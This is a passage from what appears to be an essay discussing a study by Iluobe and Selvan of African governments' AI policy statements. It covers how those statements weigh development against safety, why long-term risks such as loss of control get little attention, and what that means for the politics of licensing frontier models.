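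Attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan classed Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as promoting development while saying little about risk, whereas Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union put more weight on governance. Even the more cautious governments mostly discussed disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They gave little attention to the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, though Morocco went furthest in discussing advanced AI.

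The two researchers classified the statements using their own judgement and left some out because of language barriers. They think African governments should pay more attention to long-term risk, and they considered three reasons why those governments don't. Governments that are short of clinics and electricity may treat AI safety as a luxury. Technology companies influence what officials regard as a priority. Once a government has presented AI as its chance to catch up, caution can look like an obstacle to development. This last reason resembles the American race frame, except that the fear is of poverty rather than China.

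Iluobe and Selvan did not measure party conflict, so their study cannot show whether this framing divides African politicians. It does show that officials can neglect loss of control even when no one has made it a partisan issue. Several of these countries hold competitive elections, but almost no companies that build frontier models are based there. A Zambian politician who proposed a licence for such models would threaten few local jobs or donations, and would give opponents little reason to object.
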